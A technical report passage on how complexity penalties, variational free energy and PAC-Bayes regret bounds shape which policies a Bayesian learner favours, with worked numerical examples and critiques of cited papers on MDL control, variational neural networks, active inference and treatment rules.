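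The LLC measures how precisely one has to state the parameters around a given solution. It can rank policies in the opposite order from the length of a program that produces the same behaviour. Suppose a machine runs a policy written as a program and misreads one bit of the program with probability ε. Each misreading makes the policy fail and lowers the return by 1, so its regret is ε. A second program reads the bit three times and takes the majority. It fails only if at least two readings are wrong, so its regret is about 3ε² for small ε. The second program is longer because it must include instructions for voting.

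With β = 1 and a flat prior over ε between 0 and 1, the evidence after n episodes is about 1/n for the short program and 0.51/√n for the long one, assuming that the machine reads the voting instructions without error. After 1,000 episodes, the long program has 16 times as much evidence as the short one. So the posterior can favour a longer program because that program tolerates errors. This preference is sensible for a learner that samples from the posterior, because the average regret of a draw is 1/n for the short program and 1/(2n) for the long one.

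A prior that favors short programs counteracts this. If the voting instructions take 10 bits, the long program starts with 1/1,024 of the short one's prior probability, and its posterior probability overtakes the short one's only after about 4 million episodes. An ordinary MDL calculation with a fixed program and no errors would always select the short program, since both programs have zero regret at ε = 0 and the long one takes 10 more bits.

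### Compressing behaviour across tasks

*Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2022) applies MDL to an agent that faces many related tasks. The data are the actions that optimal policies take in those tasks, and the hypothesis is a "default policy" that summarises them. The agent acts using a separate "control policy", which for each new task maximises expected return minus α times its divergence from the default. The agent then updates the default to predict what the control policies have done so far, with a prior that favours setting unneeded parameters to zero. The method uses a variational code, which replaces the single best hypothesis with a distribution over parameters.

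The default policy is therefore the one with the short description. The control policy can depart from it when the reward is large enough, but the objective still penalizes the departure. For example, suppose there is one choice between two doors, with a prize worth 1 behind the left door, and α is 0.1. If the default tosses a coin, the best control policy under this objective goes left 95% of the time and has a regret of 0.05. If the default goes right 90% of the time, the best control policy goes left 91% of the time and has a regret of 0.09.

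The first of their two main theoretical results concerns the default policy. It assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, that each has a deterministic optimal policy and that the default always gives the optimal action a probability of at least ε. After K tasks, the default's average regret is at most

(D + 1) · log(1/ε) / √K,

where D is the divergence from the prior of the best fixed distribution over defaults in hindsight. This is regret in forecasting the optimal actions, measured against that fixed distribution. If half the tasks require going left and half going right, and nothing the default sees tells them apart, the best fixed default is a coin toss, and a regret of zero against it is of little use to the agent. The bound can also take many tasks to become informative. The loss itself can't exceed log(1/ε), so with D equal to 20 bits (13.86 nats) the bound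 gives no information until K reaches 221.

The second result concerns how many steps of gradient ascent the control policy needs to come close to the optimum in a finite environment. Moskovitz and colleagues conclude from it that a better default makes the control policy learn faster, but the inequality they print is a lower bound on the expected number of steps, and their conclusion needs an upper bound. Even read as an upper bound, the inequality gives a modest effect over much of the range. With four actions, the factor that depends on the default is 1.14 when the default and the optimal policy are identical, and 1.33 when they differ by 0.5 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions). The factor becomes large only when the total variation is close to 1, its maximum.

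The experiments support the claim of faster learning more directly. In a maze of four rooms, the agent trained for 20,000 episodes with goals in two rooms and then for another 20,000 with goals in the other two. Its default policy learned to ignore where the goal was and to encode movements useful for any goal, such as heading for the nearest door. With this default, the agent adapted to the new goals faster than one whose default had no complexity penalty, because the unpenalised default had overfitted to the old goals. An agent whose designers had hidden the goal from the default by hand also adapted quickly.

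In a second test, an input that had marked the rewarded location switched to marking the unrewarded one. The agent with the compressed default again did better than the one with the unpenalised default.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained simulated walkers and cartpoles, which are carts that balance or swing up a pole. Both learned their hardest task faster when they had already trained on more of the other tasks. The agent with an unpenalised default did very well at swinging the pole up if its previous task had also been a version of swing-up, but it never learned to do so if that task had been balancing. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, likewise reports that an agent with the MDL penalty learns a new task faster than the same architecture without it, when the new task comes from the same domain as the earlier ones.

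These comparisons measure the reward lost while learning, on tasks that share structure a short default can capture. In the walker experiments, the default learned to ignore the task label and several velocity inputs. When Moskovitz and colleagues hid the same inputs by hand from an unpenalised default, the agent improved but still didn't match the one trained with the MDL penalty. The choice of inputs therefore explains only part of the gain.

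## What changes when variational free energy is minimised instead?

Moskovitz and colleagues describe their default policy with a variational code, whose expected length is the variational free energy. Learners also minimise this quantity when they can't compute a posterior exactly, as is usual with neural networks. They look for the best distribution within a family that is easy to work with, and the choice of family can change which policy gets the most probability.

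### Why it is an upper bound

Write L(w) for nβG_n(w), φ for the prior and Z for the evidence, so that the posterior is p = φe^(−L)/Z. The variational free energy of a distribution q over parameters is

F(q) = E_q[L(w)] + KL(q, φ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q, φ), is the average of log(q/φ) under q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The formula for the posterior gives L = log φ − log p − log Z. When we substitute this into F(q), the prior cancels and leaves

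F(q) = −log Z + KL(q, p).

The first term is the free energy, which doesn't depend on q. The minimum of F(q) over all distributions is therefore the free energy, and only the posterior reaches it. If the family leaves out the posterior, the lowest F(q) within it exceeds the free energy by the divergence from that q to the posterior. Many generalisation bounds start from the same identity.

After ten episodes in the door example, the evidence is 0.146, so the minimum free energy is −log 0.146, or 1.92. If q puts all its probability on always-left, the loss is 2 and the divergence from the prior is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. The total of 2.36 exceeds the minimum by 0.44, which is −log 0.647, where 0.647 is the posterior probability of always-left. Putting all the probability on the lamp-following policy gives 3.00. A learner that must choose a single policy by minimising free energy therefore picks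 the most probable one, and its F(q) is the length of the two-part code in nats.

### A distribution with one peak

Suppose q must be Gaussian and the posterior has two separate peaks, in regions A and B of the flat-prior example. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both would put much of its mass between them, where regret is high, so the best Gaussian lies in one region. If it matches the shape of the posterior there, its excess free energy is minus the logarithm of that region's posterior mass, so it lies in the region with more mass.

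After 1,400 episodes the exact posterior gives the better region, B, about 27% of the probability, while the Gaussian gives it almost none. The Gaussian jumps from A to B at around 1,460 episodes. Its free energy never exceeds the exact posterior's by more than log 2, or 0.69, so the approximation is good throughout by this measure, but a learner that samples from it behaves quite differently from one that samples from the posterior.

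The jump also assumes that the learner finds the best Gaussian. Training usually adjusts q in small steps, so a q that starts in A would have to cross the high-regret parameters between A and B. Watanabe and Watanabe (2006) warn in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation* that the standard iterative algorithm can stop at a local minimum, so the learner may stay in A long after B has the lower variational free energy.

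### When the excess differs between regions

Many methods use a mean-field family, in which the parameters are independent under q. This restriction does not raise the minimum free energy in a region where the parameters are also independent under the posterior. If two parameters have a correlation of ρ in a Gaussian posterior, the free energy of the best mean-field q is −½ log(1 − ρ²) higher than the minimum without the restriction.

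Suppose B's ten parameters form five pairs, each with a correlation of 0.99, and B's volume is the same as before. The exact posterior still switches at 1,460 episodes. But the excess is 1.96 per pair, or 9.8 in total, so the mean-field learner switches only when 0.02n = 4 log n + 9.8, at about 2,010 episodes. At 2,000 episodes the exact odds are 15,000 to 1 for B, but the best mean-field q is still in A.

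Within either region, a draw from the mean-field q has the same average regret as a draw from the exact posterior. q is narrower than the posterior and ignores its correlations, but in a quadratic basin the effects of these two differences on regret cancel. All the extra regret from the approximation comes from choosing the wrong region, and at 2,000 episodes it is about 0.018 per episode.

The approximation can also make the switch happen earlier. If the correlated parameters are A's two sensitive ones, only A has an excess, and the switch comes at about 1,340 episodes.

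In these examples the excess doesn't depend on n, but it can grow with n if a region is curved. Suppose regret is (a² + b² − 1)², so every point on the unit circle is optimal. The exact posterior spreads around the circle and has a complexity penalty of ½ log n. A Gaussian can't follow the curve, so it concentrates near one point, and its width along the circle shrinks as n^(−1/4). This adds ¼ log n to the penalty.

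If all eight of A's insensitive directions curve in this way, A's coefficient of log n rises from 1 to 3. B's stays at 5, so the difference between them halves. Ignoring constants, the switch to B then comes at about 650 episodes instead of 1,460. Although the approximation is poorer, it switches to the better policy sooner because it misses most of the volume that had favoured A.

### How the penalty grows in singular models

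The exact penalty in a singular model is λ log n to leading order. Watanabe and Watanabe studied the corresponding variational penalty for Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as coming from several normal distributions. They fit K components to data from a mixture of K₀ components in M dimensions. In their q, the parameters are independent of the hidden labels for which component produced each observation.

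Watanabe and Watanabe's upper bound on the variational coefficient is 13.5 for K = 5, K₀ = 2 and M = 10, with a flat prior on the mixing proportions. The coefficient is 27 for the BIC, which counts all the parameters, and at most 12 for exact Bayesian learning. They also prove a lower bound on the variational coefficient, but it doesn't match the upper bound. They conjecture that the upper bound is the true value, and their simulations with 100 and 1,000 observations are consistent with this.

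If the conjecture holds, the excess in this example grows at least as fast as 1.5 log n. Watanabe and Watanabe call the difference rather small because it doesn't increase with the dimension of the data. But it is large when comparing posterior masses, since at 1,000 observations an excess of 1.5 log n changes the odds against an alternative with no excess by a factor of about 32,000.

The prior also determines whether the fitted mixture uses its spare components. In ten dimensions, the learner empties them if the Dirichlet prior on the mixing proportions has a parameter of at most 5.5. With a larger parameter, which favours more even proportions, the learner uses all five components and the coefficient rises to 27, its value in the BIC.

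In exact Bayesian learning, the expected error in predicting the next observation equals the expected increase in free energy from adding that observation, once we subtract the entropy of the data. The remaining free energy grows roughly as λ log n, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, so the same λ appears in both the free energy and the prediction error. This relation fails for a variational approximation. In Watanabe and Watanabe's simulations, the coefficient of the variational free energy rose in proportion to the number of components, while the prediction error hardly rose.

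Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, extend this point to neural networks. They give the variational free energy and the prediction error separate coefficients. The free energy's coefficient can't be below λ, but the error's can be larger or smaller than the free energy's. If it is larger, an approximation that is close as measured by free energy may still predict badly.

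In their experiments, they trained normalising flows, which turn a simple distribution into a more complicated one through a series of invertible steps. They compared a Gaussian starting distribution with one designed for singular models. In one set of networks with 115 hidden units and a small flow, the Gaussian gave lower variational free energy but worse predictions. Free energy and predictive performance ranked the starting distributions the same way only for linear networks.

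Wei and Lau also show that the log n part of the excess is avoidable in principle. They change coordinates to straighten the region of good parameters, so that a simple q can follow it. For the circle above, polar coordinates let q spread evenly over the angle and be narrow in the radius. The required coordinates exist for a wide class of models but are almost never practical to compute, so the flow has to learn an approximation.

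### Overpruning

A network can also reduce its variational free energy by no longer using some of its hidden units. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018), a mean-field network with 50 hidden units learned to predict Boston house prices. By the end of training, 39 of the units had output weights with posteriors concentrated near zero and incoming weights with posteriors that had returned to the prior. The variational free energy kept falling throughout training, but after an initial improvement the predictions got worse on both the training and test data, which means the network was underfitting.

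A unit with 13 incoming weights and one output weight shows why this happens. Suppose the data move each weight far enough from its prior to add 1 nat to the KL divergence, or 14 nats in total. If the output weight instead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 4.1 nats under a standard normal prior. The incoming weights then have no effect on the output and can return to the prior, where they add nothing. Pruning the unit therefore lowers the KL divergence by 9.9 nats, so minimising free energy keeps the unit only if it reduces the total loss by more than that. At 0.02 nats per observation, this takes more than 495 observations.

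The exact posterior would not become confident that an output weight is zero merely because there are few data. Trippe and Turner confirmed that pruning wasn't just a failure of training. They generated data from a network with 50 units and started q at the true weights, and training still pruned many of the units, though fewer when there were more data.

Trippe and Turner also found that a richer family can give worse predictions. They compared Gaussians with fixed variances, mean-field Gaussians with learned variances, and Gaussians that also allow correlations within a layer. Each family contains the one before it, so for a given prior its best variational free energy can't be worse. Yet on the Boston data the average test log-likelihood fell from −2.54 to −2.62 to −2.89 as the families got richer. This order isn't universal, since the mean-field family did better than fixed variances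 on a dataset about concrete. The comparison with the richest family is also less controlled, because they couldn't use the same technique for reducing gradient noise for that family.

Adding units can make the problem worse. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and any fixed dataset, the mean prediction of the best mean-field q goes to zero as the number of units grows. The exact posterior still fits the data in this limit.

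The proof by Coker and colleagues starts by setting q equal to the prior, which gives the same variational free energy at every width. The best q can't have a higher free energy, so its divergence from the prior stays below a fixed limit at any width. Because the prior on each output weight tightens as the network widens, this limit forces the mean output towards zero. The theorem covers one type of activation function and regression with a single output. In experiments, they saw the same behaviour with two other activation functions.

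### Reward minus divergence from a default policy

The variational identity also applies when q is a distribution over actions. Let π₀ be a default policy, and suppose that an agent chooses π to maximise

E_π[r] − KL(π, π₀)/β.

Multiplying by −β turns this into a variational free energy with a loss of −βr and π₀ as the prior. If π is unrestricted, the optimum is therefore

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(βr(a)) / Z.

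Suppose one action earns 1.0 and has a default probability of 0.01, while another earns 0.8 and has a default probability of 0.99. The odds in favour of the better action are then e^(0.2β)/99.

| β | Probability of the better action | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.198 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.186 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 40 | 97% | 0.006 |

The better action becomes the more probable one only when β exceeds log(99)/0.2, or about 23. At β = 10, the optimal policy scores 0.806 on the penalised objective, and the default, which almost always takes the worse action, scores 0.802. Always taking the better action gives no regret but scores only 0.54, because its divergence of 4.6 nats lowers its score by 0.46.

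Whether this is a fault depends on what the penalty represents. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses a free energy to describe agents with bounded rationality, which trade expected utility against the computation needed to find a good action. If we read 1/β as the utility deducted for each nat of information processing, the agent at β = 10 is right not to accept a deduction of 0.46 for a gain of 0.198. Its regret is zero when the return includes deductions for computation. When nothing is deducted for computation, β is infinite and the agent maximises expected utility. If the penalty is only a device that makes training more stable, the agent at β = 10 loses 0.186 of reward.

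Developers use the same objective to fine-tune language models, with the pre-trained model as the default. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating the pre-trained model on the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the derivation. Its β multiplies the penalty, so it is the inverse of the β used here.

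The objective contains the divergence from the trained model to the pre-trained one, but maximising the objective minimises the divergence from the trained model to the target π₀exp(βr)/Z. If the network can't represent the target, it may put most of its probability on one kind of good answer and too little on others, like a Gaussian fitted to a distribution with two peaks.

Training can also stop well short of this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has diverged by a certain amount. It cites experiments in which the penalty increased the proxy reward used in training, but not the true reward, for the same divergence. The formula therefore describes the target of training better than it describes the finished model. Even a model that reached the target could have high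 regret if the reward it learned from was wrong.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science that treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. An agent updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy. To plan, it scores sequences of actions by their expected free energy, which has three parts:

- risk, the divergence of the predicted states from a distribution of preferred states;
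- ambiguity, the expected uncertainty of observations given the states;
- novelty, the expected information about the agent's model of the world, which lowers the total.

None of these is regret. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives the goal a probability of 0.9. An action sequence that always reaches the goal has a risk of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while one that reaches it 90% of the time has a risk of zero. If the two sequences have the same ambiguity and novelty, the agent prefers the one that fails 10% of the time.

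*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) reports simulations in which some suboptimal action sequences became more probable than optimal ones. It compares agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them. In the standard method it uses, a sequence is more probable when the sum of its expected free energy and the variational free energy calculated for that sequence is lower.

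The first task was a T-shaped maze with 64 possible sequences, and ten agents of each type trained for 100 episodes. The optimal sequence began to stand out after about 20 episodes, and although some suboptimal sequences gained probability, they never overtook it. The second task was a three-by-three grid with 256 sequences, six of them optimal, and training lasted 180 episodes. All the agents reached the goal in episode 37 or 38, depending on their type, but in some later episodes fewer than half did. Some suboptimal sequences overtook optimal ones and stayed competitive late in training, when the agents had had plenty of time to learn how the grid worked.

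These suboptimal sequences had higher variational free energy than the optimal alternatives, but their expected free energy was lower by a larger margin. So the complexity penalty in the variational free energy doesn't explain the result. The study leaves open why the expected free energy was so low for these sequences, and why performance didn't suffer more. It used only ten agents of each type and one small grid, which isn't enough to show how common the effect is.

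Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, look for conditions under which an agent of this kind learns the truth and keeps its regret under control. In each round their agent chooses the query that maximises

c × (expected information gain) − (expected energy),

where the energy is the agent's own estimate of regret and c is its curiosity. Their main condition is that c is large enough for at least one query to have a score of zero or more. The chosen query then does too, so its expected energy is at most c times its information gain.

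For learning, they also assume that the prior has a finite entropy H₀ and that the wrong hypotheses predict more energy than the true one, by at least A on average. The total expected information gain is at most H₀, so the expected posterior mass on wrong hypotheses, summed over all rounds, is at most cH₀/A. With 2²⁰ equally probable hypotheses, c = 2 and A = 0.1, this sum is at most 277, so the average per round falls below 0.05 after about 5,500 rounds. The theorem is stated for the mass in the final round, but the proof establishes it only for the average over rounds.

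The curiosity condition becomes harder to meet as the agent learns. If noise keeps the expected energy at 0.1 or more while no query gives more than 0.001 nats of information, c must be at least 100. A larger c also weakens the bound, because the agent may explore more.

A second theorem bounds cumulative regret when the unknown function is drawn from a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth functions. The bound grows with the number of rounds T, although Li and colleagues call the result "no-regret". Its main term is proportional to √(Tρ), up to a logarithmic factor, where ρ is the most information that T queries can provide. Regret per round goes to zero only if ρ grows slowly enough, c doesn't grow too fast and the agent's estimate of regret becomes accurate. An estimate that could be wrong by 0.05 in every round adds 50 to the bound over 1,000 rounds. In their simulations of power grids,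 a constant bias in the agent's estimate of the objective made cumulative regret grow roughly linearly.

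## What regret bounds follow from a posterior?

A complexity penalty can keep a learner on a worse policy, but it also makes the learner less likely to choose policies that look good only by chance. Regret bounds limit how far a policy's true regret, G, can exceed its empirical regret, G_n, and many use a penalty that depends on the prior.

### A bound for every policy at once

Hoeffding's inequality covers a single policy chosen in advance. If the episodes are independent and each episode's recorded regret lies in an interval of length 1, then G exceeds G_n by more than s with probability at most exp(−2ns²). The inequality doesn't cover the policy with the lowest G_n, because the data determine which policy that is. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, therefore looks for a bound that holds for all policies simultaneously. For a finite set of policies, adding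 up their failure probabilities gives such a bound.

The same argument works for a countable set if we divide the permitted failure probability, δ, among the policies in proportion to their prior probabilities φ(w). Setting exp(−2ns²) equal to δφ(w) and solving for s gives the allowance for each policy. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every policy satisfies

G(w) ≤ G_n(w) + √[(log(1/φ(w)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

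Suppose policies A and B take 5 and 25 bits to encode, and A's observed regret is 0.02 higher. With δ = 0.05, the allowance is 1.80/√n for A and 3.19/√n for B. A has the lower bound until the difference between the allowances, 1.39/√n, falls to 0.02 at about 4,800 episodes. With β = 1, B becomes the more probable policy under the posterior at 693 episodes. The table gives B's extra penalty under each rule, in units of regret per episode.

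| Episodes | Extra penalty on B in the bound | Extra penalty on B in the posterior, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 693 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| 4,800 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Although the worse policy, A, remains more probable for 693 episodes, the posterior penalises B less than the worst-case guarantee does from about 100 episodes onward. A learner that always followed the policy with the lower bound would lose about 97 more than one that followed B from the start, while a learner that followed the more probable policy would lose 13.86 more. If the gap were 0.002, A would have the lower bound for about 480,000 episodes, and the first learner's extra loss would rise to 967, while the second's wouldn't change.

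Showing that A is worse would require a lower bound on A's regret, but the comparison above uses only upper bounds. Before episode 4,800, A has the better guarantee, but B may still be the better policy. The guarantee is also pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible returns and the bound treats the errors in A's and B's estimates separately even when both come from the same episodes.

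The calculation is too optimistic if the learner estimates regret by importance sampling from coin-tossing data, because the weights then go up to 2 and the recorded regrets can span an interval of length 2. The allowances then double, and the switch comes at about 19,000 episodes. With ten binary choices per episode, all made by coin tossing, the weights go up to 1,024 and the allowances can be about a thousand times as large.

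### A policy drawn from the posterior

Adding up failure probabilities doesn't work for a continuous family, where no single policy has positive prior probability. PAC-Bayes bounds solve this problem by bounding the average regret of a distribution over policies. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means that the bound holds with high probability over the data. Alquier presents one due to Olivier Catoni. In the notation used here, with losses in [0, 1] and β fixed in advance, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution q satisfies

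E_q[G] ≤ E_q[G_n] + β/8 + (KL(q, φ) + log(1/δ)) / (nβ).

The proof starts from an exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality. For any fixed policy, the expected value of exp(nβ(G − G_n)) over possible datasets is at most exp(nβ²/8). Because the prior doesn't depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from the prior. For each dataset, the variational identity for free energy shows that the logarithm of this average over policies equals the maximum, over all q, of nβE_q[G − G_n] − KL(q, φ). By Markov's inequality, the average over policies exceeds 1/δ times its expected value over datasets with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by nβ gives the bound.

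Together, the terms that depend on q equal its variational free energy divided by nβ. The Gibbs posterior therefore minimises them, and their minimum is F/(nβ), where F is the free energy. The guarantee for a draw from the Gibbs posterior is therefore

E[G] ≤ β/8 + (F + log(1/δ)) / (nβ).

The same formula holds for the posterior restricted to one region, with the region's free energy in place of F. At a fixed β, the region with more posterior mass therefore has a lower upper bound on the average regret of a draw from it. This connects posterior mass only to an upper bound on regret. At β = 1, that bound can't go below β/8 = 0.125, whatever the data, so it is too loose to show that a region's regret is within 0.02 of the best.

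A useful guarantee requires a smaller β. If K is the divergence plus log(1/δ), the last two terms of Catoni's bound are smallest when β = √(8K/n), where they sum to √(K/2n). Alquier prints the logarithm on the wrong side of the fraction in his formula for this β. For a distribution that puts everything on one policy, the divergence is log(1/φ(w)), so the bound reduces to the one for countable sets. A Gibbs posterior with β = 0.14 would switch from A to B at about 4,800 episodes, which is also where the bound switches. In the flat-prior example, optimising β separately for each region moves the switch from 1,460 episodes to about 13,000.

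The best β may depend on the data, which the theorem doesn't allow. A standard remedy, described by Alquier, is to fix a list of candidate values beforehand and add the logarithm of their number to K. If each value is e times the one before, ten values cover the range of nβ from 1 to about 8,000 and add only 2.3 nats to K.

### The average draw and the most probable policy

Catoni's bound limits the regret averaged over the posterior, and the most probable policy may be much worse than that average. A policy with posterior mass m and regret G(w) contributes mG(w) to the average. Because regret is never negative, this contribution can't exceed the average, so the policy's regret is at most the average divided by m. If the average is 0.05, a policy with 65% of the mass has a regret of at most 0.077. But if the most probable of many policies has only 5% of the mass, it could have a regret of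 1.

In a discrete set, the countable-class formula can instead bound the most probable policy directly, with a penalty term of log(1/φ(w)). This doesn't work for a neural network, because a single point in a continuous parameter space has an infinite divergence from a prior with a density, which makes the bound infinite. The bound can be finite only for a distribution with some width around that point. If the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between parameters, and the prior is Gaussian, Alquier's choice of width adds (d/2) log n to the divergence for d parameters. This is the BIC's penalty again, although it appears under a square root in the guarantee with the best β.

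A learner that samples one policy from a Gibbs posterior and keeps it has the same numerical guarantee as the average, but the failure probability δ now also includes the chance of an unlucky draw. Alquier gives a separate theorem for a single draw, in which the logarithm of q(w)/φ(w) for the sampled policy replaces the divergence. For a Gibbs posterior, this logarithm is F − nβG_n(w). Substituting it cancels the policy's own empirical regret and leaves the same right-hand side as before, β/8 + (F + log(1/δ))/(nβ).

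The guarantees can be uninformative for large families. Alquier considers a small image classifier with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1. With 10,000 training images, equal priors and no training errors, the formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the error rate (he prints 13.58), though an error rate can't exceed 1. With a million images the bound is 0.59, still above the 0.5 expected from random guessing between two classes.

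Better priors greatly improve these bounds. Alquier reports that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used one part of the data to construct the prior and the rest to evaluate the bound. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they obtained a guaranteed error rate of 0.0279 for networks with a test error of about 0.02. The divergence was small because the prior was already near good networks. A policy learner can use the same approach if it computes the bound on episodes it didn't use for the prior.

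### Choosing a policy in every round

The bounds above apply to a learner that collects its data first and then chooses. In sequential choice, the learner picks a policy in every round, and its losses count from the first round. Exponential weights draws each round's policy from a Gibbs posterior based on the losses so far. Suppose that the learner finds out after each round what every policy would have lost, and that all losses lie in [0, 1].

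Let Z_t be the sum over policies of the prior times exp(−β × total loss after t rounds). The ratio Z_t/Z_(t−1) is the average of exp(−β × loss) over the distribution from which the learner draws in round t. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is at most exp(−β × expected loss + β²/8). Multiplying these ratios over T rounds gives an upper limit on Z_T. A lower limit comes from keeping a single policy's term in the sum, as in the argument for the log loss of a Bayesian mixture. Combining the two gives

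expected cumulative regret against w ≤ log(1/φ(w))/β + Tβ/8.

The first term is like the constant bound for forecasting under log loss. The second term appears because policies' losses are not log losses, and it grows with every round. The fixed β that minimizes the bound is √(8 log(1/φ(w))/T), which gives a bound of √(T log(1/φ(w))/2). For the 25-bit policy and 10,000 rounds, that β is 0.12 and the regret is at most 294, or 0.029 per round. With β = 1, the bound is 1,267.

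This argument does not assume that the rounds are independent, or even random. The losses can follow any sequence fixed in advance. On such a sequence, following the most probable policy can fail badly. Suppose two policies have equal priors, and in round one the first loses 0.5 and the second loses nothing. In every later round, the policy with the smaller total loss so far loses 1 and the other loses nothing, so the lead changes after every round. A learner that follows the more probable policy loses 1 in each round from the second onward. Over 1,000 rounds it loses at least 999, while each policy loses only about 500. Exponential weights with a suitable β loses at most 19 more than the better of the two.

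The learner in this setting sees the losses of policies it didn't follow. A learner that sees only the outcome of its own action has to estimate those losses by importance sampling. The estimates have a wider range than the losses themselves, so the bound above doesn't apply without modification.

### When regret can fall as 1/n

Both kinds of bound so far give an average regret that falls as 1/√n. No method can do better in the worst case, but faster rates are often possible. Alquier explains the main condition for this, named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. It compares each policy's loss with that of the best policy, w*, in the same episode. There has to be a constant K such that, for every policy in the set,

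E[(loss of w − loss of w*)²] ≤ K · (G(w) − G(w*)).

Under this condition, a policy that is nearly as good as the best one must also produce nearly the same losses from episode to episode. The noise in the comparison then shrinks with the gap between the two policies, so detecting a small gap takes fewer episodes than it would without the condition.

The door task with a perfectly reliable lamp satisfies the condition with K = 1. Always-left differs from the lamp-following policy only in green episodes, where it loses 1, so the squared difference averages 0.2, which equals always-left's regret. The condition also holds with K = 1 whenever per-episode regrets lie between 0 and 1 and no episode can beat the optimal expected return, which Elliott and colleagues assume in their proof about the best minima.

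If the lamp is sometimes wrong and correctly indicates the prize with probability ½ + τ, K is 1/(2τ) for deterministic policies. A lamp that is right 90% of the time gives K = 1.25, and one that is right 51% of the time gives K = 50. In the second case, two policies can lose in quite different episodes and still have almost the same average loss. Alquier also lists a sufficient condition for continuous problems, which is that the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast with the parameters.

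For losses in [0, 1], the resulting theorem sets β to 1/max(2K, 1). If the best policy has zero regret, as it does when regret is measured within the set, the average regret of a draw from the Gibbs posterior is at most

2 · max(2K, 1) · log(1/φ(w*)) / n.

This average is over datasets as well as draws. For a 25-bit best policy and K = 1, the bound is 69/n, or 0.007 after 10,000 episodes, compared with 0.029 for the corresponding 1/√n bound. With K = 50, the 1/n bound becomes 3,466/n and is the smaller of the two only after about 1.4 million episodes, so a fast rate with a large constant may have no practical use.

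The condition also helps to judge the choice of β = 1 for A and B. Suppose, as before, that the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 per episode. Its mean square is 0.01 + 0.02², or 0.0104, which is 0.52 times the gap of 0.02. If every other policy also satisfies the condition with K = 0.52, the theorem's recommended β is 0.96. So β = 1 is close to the recommended value when the comparison is this precise, although it is about seven times too large by the Hoeffding bound. The fast bound then guarantees an average regret below 0.02 after about 1,800 episodes, while the 1/√n bound guarantees it only after about 21,700.

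More generally, β can stay constant under Bernstein's condition, and the number of episodes before a switch is proportional to 1/gap. In the worst case, β has to shrink as 1/√n, and the number of episodes is proportional to 1/gap². There are also intermediate cases. If the right-hand side of the condition contains the gap raised to the power 1/κ, for some κ ≥ 1, the rate is n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). This is 1/n for κ = 1 and n^(−2/3) for κ = 2, and it approaches 1/√n as κ grows.

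Computing K requires knowing the best policy, so a learner usually can't verify the condition from its data. Alquier therefore classes the fast bound as an oracle inequality, which compares the learner with the best available policy but doesn't give a computable certificate. He notes that computable PAC-Bayes certificates with a 1/n rate are harder to obtain unless the best policy makes no errors.

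### Posteriors for treatment rules

Economists call some simple policies treatment rules. A treatment rule uses a person's characteristics to decide whether that person gets, say, job training, and its regret is the average welfare lost compared with the best rule in a given class. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, Ye (2026) puts the prior on the distribution of the data and derives rules from the resulting posterior, which this report calls an environment posterior. Ye notes that Kitagawa and colleagues (2023) instead placed the prior directly on linear treatment rules. If the posterior over rules is a Gibbs posterior based on welfare, Catoni's bound applies to a rule drawn from it.

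In its simplest form, Ye's method gives each person in an experiment a random positive weight and finds the rule with the highest weighted welfare. Repeating this with new weights produces draws from the posterior. The method divides each person's outcome by the known probability of the treatment they received, which is importance sampling for a single decision.

Ye's main theorem concerns the true regret of the rule that is optimal under one such draw. For any sequence C_n that grows without limit, however slowly, the posterior probability that this regret is at most

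C_n · √(v/n)

converges to 1 as the number of people, n, grows. Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of people whom the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For linear rules based on two characteristics, v is at most 3. Ye calls the result a policy-relevant version of posterior contraction, which statisticians usually measure as a distance between distributions.

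The proof splits the error into two parts: the difference between the true distribution and the sample, and the difference between the sample and a draw from the posterior. For each part, it uses the largest error in welfare over all rules in the class. A finite VC dimension ensures that both errors shrink as 1/√n. The theorem gives a rate but no usable number for a particular dataset, because C_n is unspecified.

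Ye also proves that the rule that maximises expected welfare under the whole posterior has expected regret of at most a constant times √(v/n). This bound holds uniformly over all bounded outcomes that satisfy the other assumptions, and no method can improve on the rate in the worst case. The rule chooses the policy that maximises a weighted average of welfare under the prior guess and welfare in the sample, where the prior counts as a fixed number of observations. For example, if the prior counts as 100 observations and favours policy A by 0.14, while the data favour policy B by 0.02, the learner switches to B after 700 observations.

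This prior encodes a guess about the data and does not penalize complicated rules. The restriction to a class with a small v limits overfitting instead. If the class grows to include every possible rule, v becomes infinite and the bound no longer applies.

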